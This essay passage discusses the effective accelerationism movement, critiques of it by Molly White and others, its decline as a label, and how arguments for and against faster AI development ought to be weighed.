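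People also use labels to identify their opponents. In the 2023 conversation transcribed on diyhpl.us, Jezos recalled that the founders "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on what he called the hall monitor complex, meaning people who want to control others' lives. "We bonded over that," he said. Criticizing shared opponents is probably a good way to form friendships, but it makes a position harder to revise. An accelerationist who comes to think that one kind of model needs more testing risks sounding like a decel, and a campaigner who decides that a pause would be too long has a similar problem.

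The technology critic Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that both effective altruism and effective accelerationism let people brand themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders, and that both can justify almost anything. An effective altruist can take a job with a weapons company and promise to donate the salary. An accelerationist can dismiss any present harm by pointing to enormous future benefits. White asks which billionaires have adopted one of these philosophies and concluded that their own wealth was indefensible. She also thinks that talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, distracts people from biased algorithms and badly paid workers.

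White's complaint would be serious if it were true, because a principle that permits everything gives no guidance. But it fits an appeal to the "will of the universe" better than it fits effective altruism. Someone who says their well-paid job saves lives is making a claim about numbers, and others can ask to see the donations. White grants that some effective altruists give away a large share of their income and live modestly. She also describes artificial general intelligence as a "truly sentient" being, but most arguments about its dangers require only that it be capable.

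### The decline of e/acc as a label

An essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026 declared the movement mostly dead. Its author remembers it peaking in the summer of 2024, when start-up founders, venture capitalists and far-right attention-seekers were all adding the same suffix to their profiles in rebellion. By 2026, in the author's opinion, hardly anyone mentioned it. The author attributes this to two changes: believing in AI stopped setting people apart once everybody agreed that AI was important, and the technology became associated with mediocre products and students' fears about finding a job.

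This is one person's impression, and the essay doesn't count posts or profiles. A reader of Grace's post similarly recalled large e/acc meet-ups in London that no longer take place, although smaller ones continue under different names. Another reader thought that a movement needs to give its members something important to do, and that e/acc supporters could do little except post on Twitter. A reply to the April essay raised the possibility that e/acc faded because it won. If it wanted a technology industry free to build without much regulation, it had less to campaign for once Washington agreed.

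The policy can therefore do well even if the label disappears. President Trump has refused to slow AI down, and he didn't need to call himself an e/acc. The label hasn't disappeared completely, since Andreessen's firm was still presenting Verdon as its champion in a debate with Buterin that spring.

In another essay, *The end of my childhood*, Buterin observes that someone can build a whole identity around tax rates and public health care, then feel lost ten years later when people talk about "wokeness" and "e/acc" instead. If the April essay is right, e/acc itself became an old subject after only about four years.

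### What manifestos do well and papers do badly

Andreessen's manifesto prompted many replies. Buterin's essay opens with it and lists responses by Noah Smith, Robin Hanson, Ezra Klein and several others. Fortune (2023) described Buterin's essay as a 10,000-word response to the manifesto. A cautious article with the same opinions might have attracted far less attention, and Buterin might not have coined the term d/acc.

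Andreessen's talk of murder is a slogan, but it rests on the same good premise as Bostrom's comparison with surgery, that people die while AI is delayed. Bostrom also works out how many deaths a given delay involves, what risk would outweigh them, and which assumptions reverse the answer. A reader who dismisses the manifesto would therefore still have to answer the paper.

Formal work can mislead people in ways that a manifesto can't, because readers trust it more. Bostrom's critics on LessWrong objected that his choice of moral view nearly determines the result. If only people now alive count, and only superintelligence can give them very long lives, large gambles will look attractive even without the equations. One critic pointed out that Bostrom works through eight patterns of safety progress and several discount rates but doesn't estimate how likely ordinary medicine is to extend people's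 lives in the next few decades. He does calculate how such medicine would change the best delay, but readers could easily assume that the whole model is as careful as its most detailed parts.

Another critic expected people to quote the paper to back up a vague sense that acceleration is desirable, although Bostrom denies that it supports any particular policy and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He can't control who quotes him, but he did choose memorable phrases, such as "Swift to harbor, slow to berth", that could easily become slogans on social media.

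### Refuting the advocates and refuting the claim

White's remarks about billionaires and Grace's doubts about e/acc are both about the people who argue for speed, but readers could easily draw conclusions from them about speed itself.

If an investor would praise fast AI development whether or not it was safe, his praise is no evidence about its safety, and we should believe what we believed before he spoke. His wealth shouldn't make us more worried either. The same applies to the head of a leading AI company who calls for a slowdown that would protect the company's lead. Motives matter much more when we have to take someone's word for something, such as the results of a safety test that no outsider has seen.

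A bad argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. Even if thermodynamics doesn't favour AI, the risk could still be low and the benefits large. If many able people had searched for years for a good argument and found only bad ones, that would be some evidence that no good one exists. But the founders of e/acc say they put their notes together quickly, so if they failed to find one, that is only weak evidence. Grace can't remember hearing a credible reply to the arguments for AI risk from anyone in e/acc, but she thinks credible replies exist.

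One participant in the discussion of her post took a position of this kind but declined the label. This person is "pro-AI" but not an optimist, expects there may be major catastrophes, and opposes technology bans on principle. They welcome safety research, because wanting safety features doesn't make someone an enemy of cars. The position is more coherent than the e/acc notes, but its flaw is that evidence that AI is dangerous hardly affects it. It would do badly on the third test, because it is hard to see what discovery short of certain extinction would change the conclusion.

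To show that acceleration is a mistake, a critic has to answer Barnett's argument about how much risk a delay would remove, not only Jezos's argument about entropy. An accelerationist who wants to dismiss a slowdown has to do more than criticize the 2023 letter and must answer the case for a slowdown that other countries would join.
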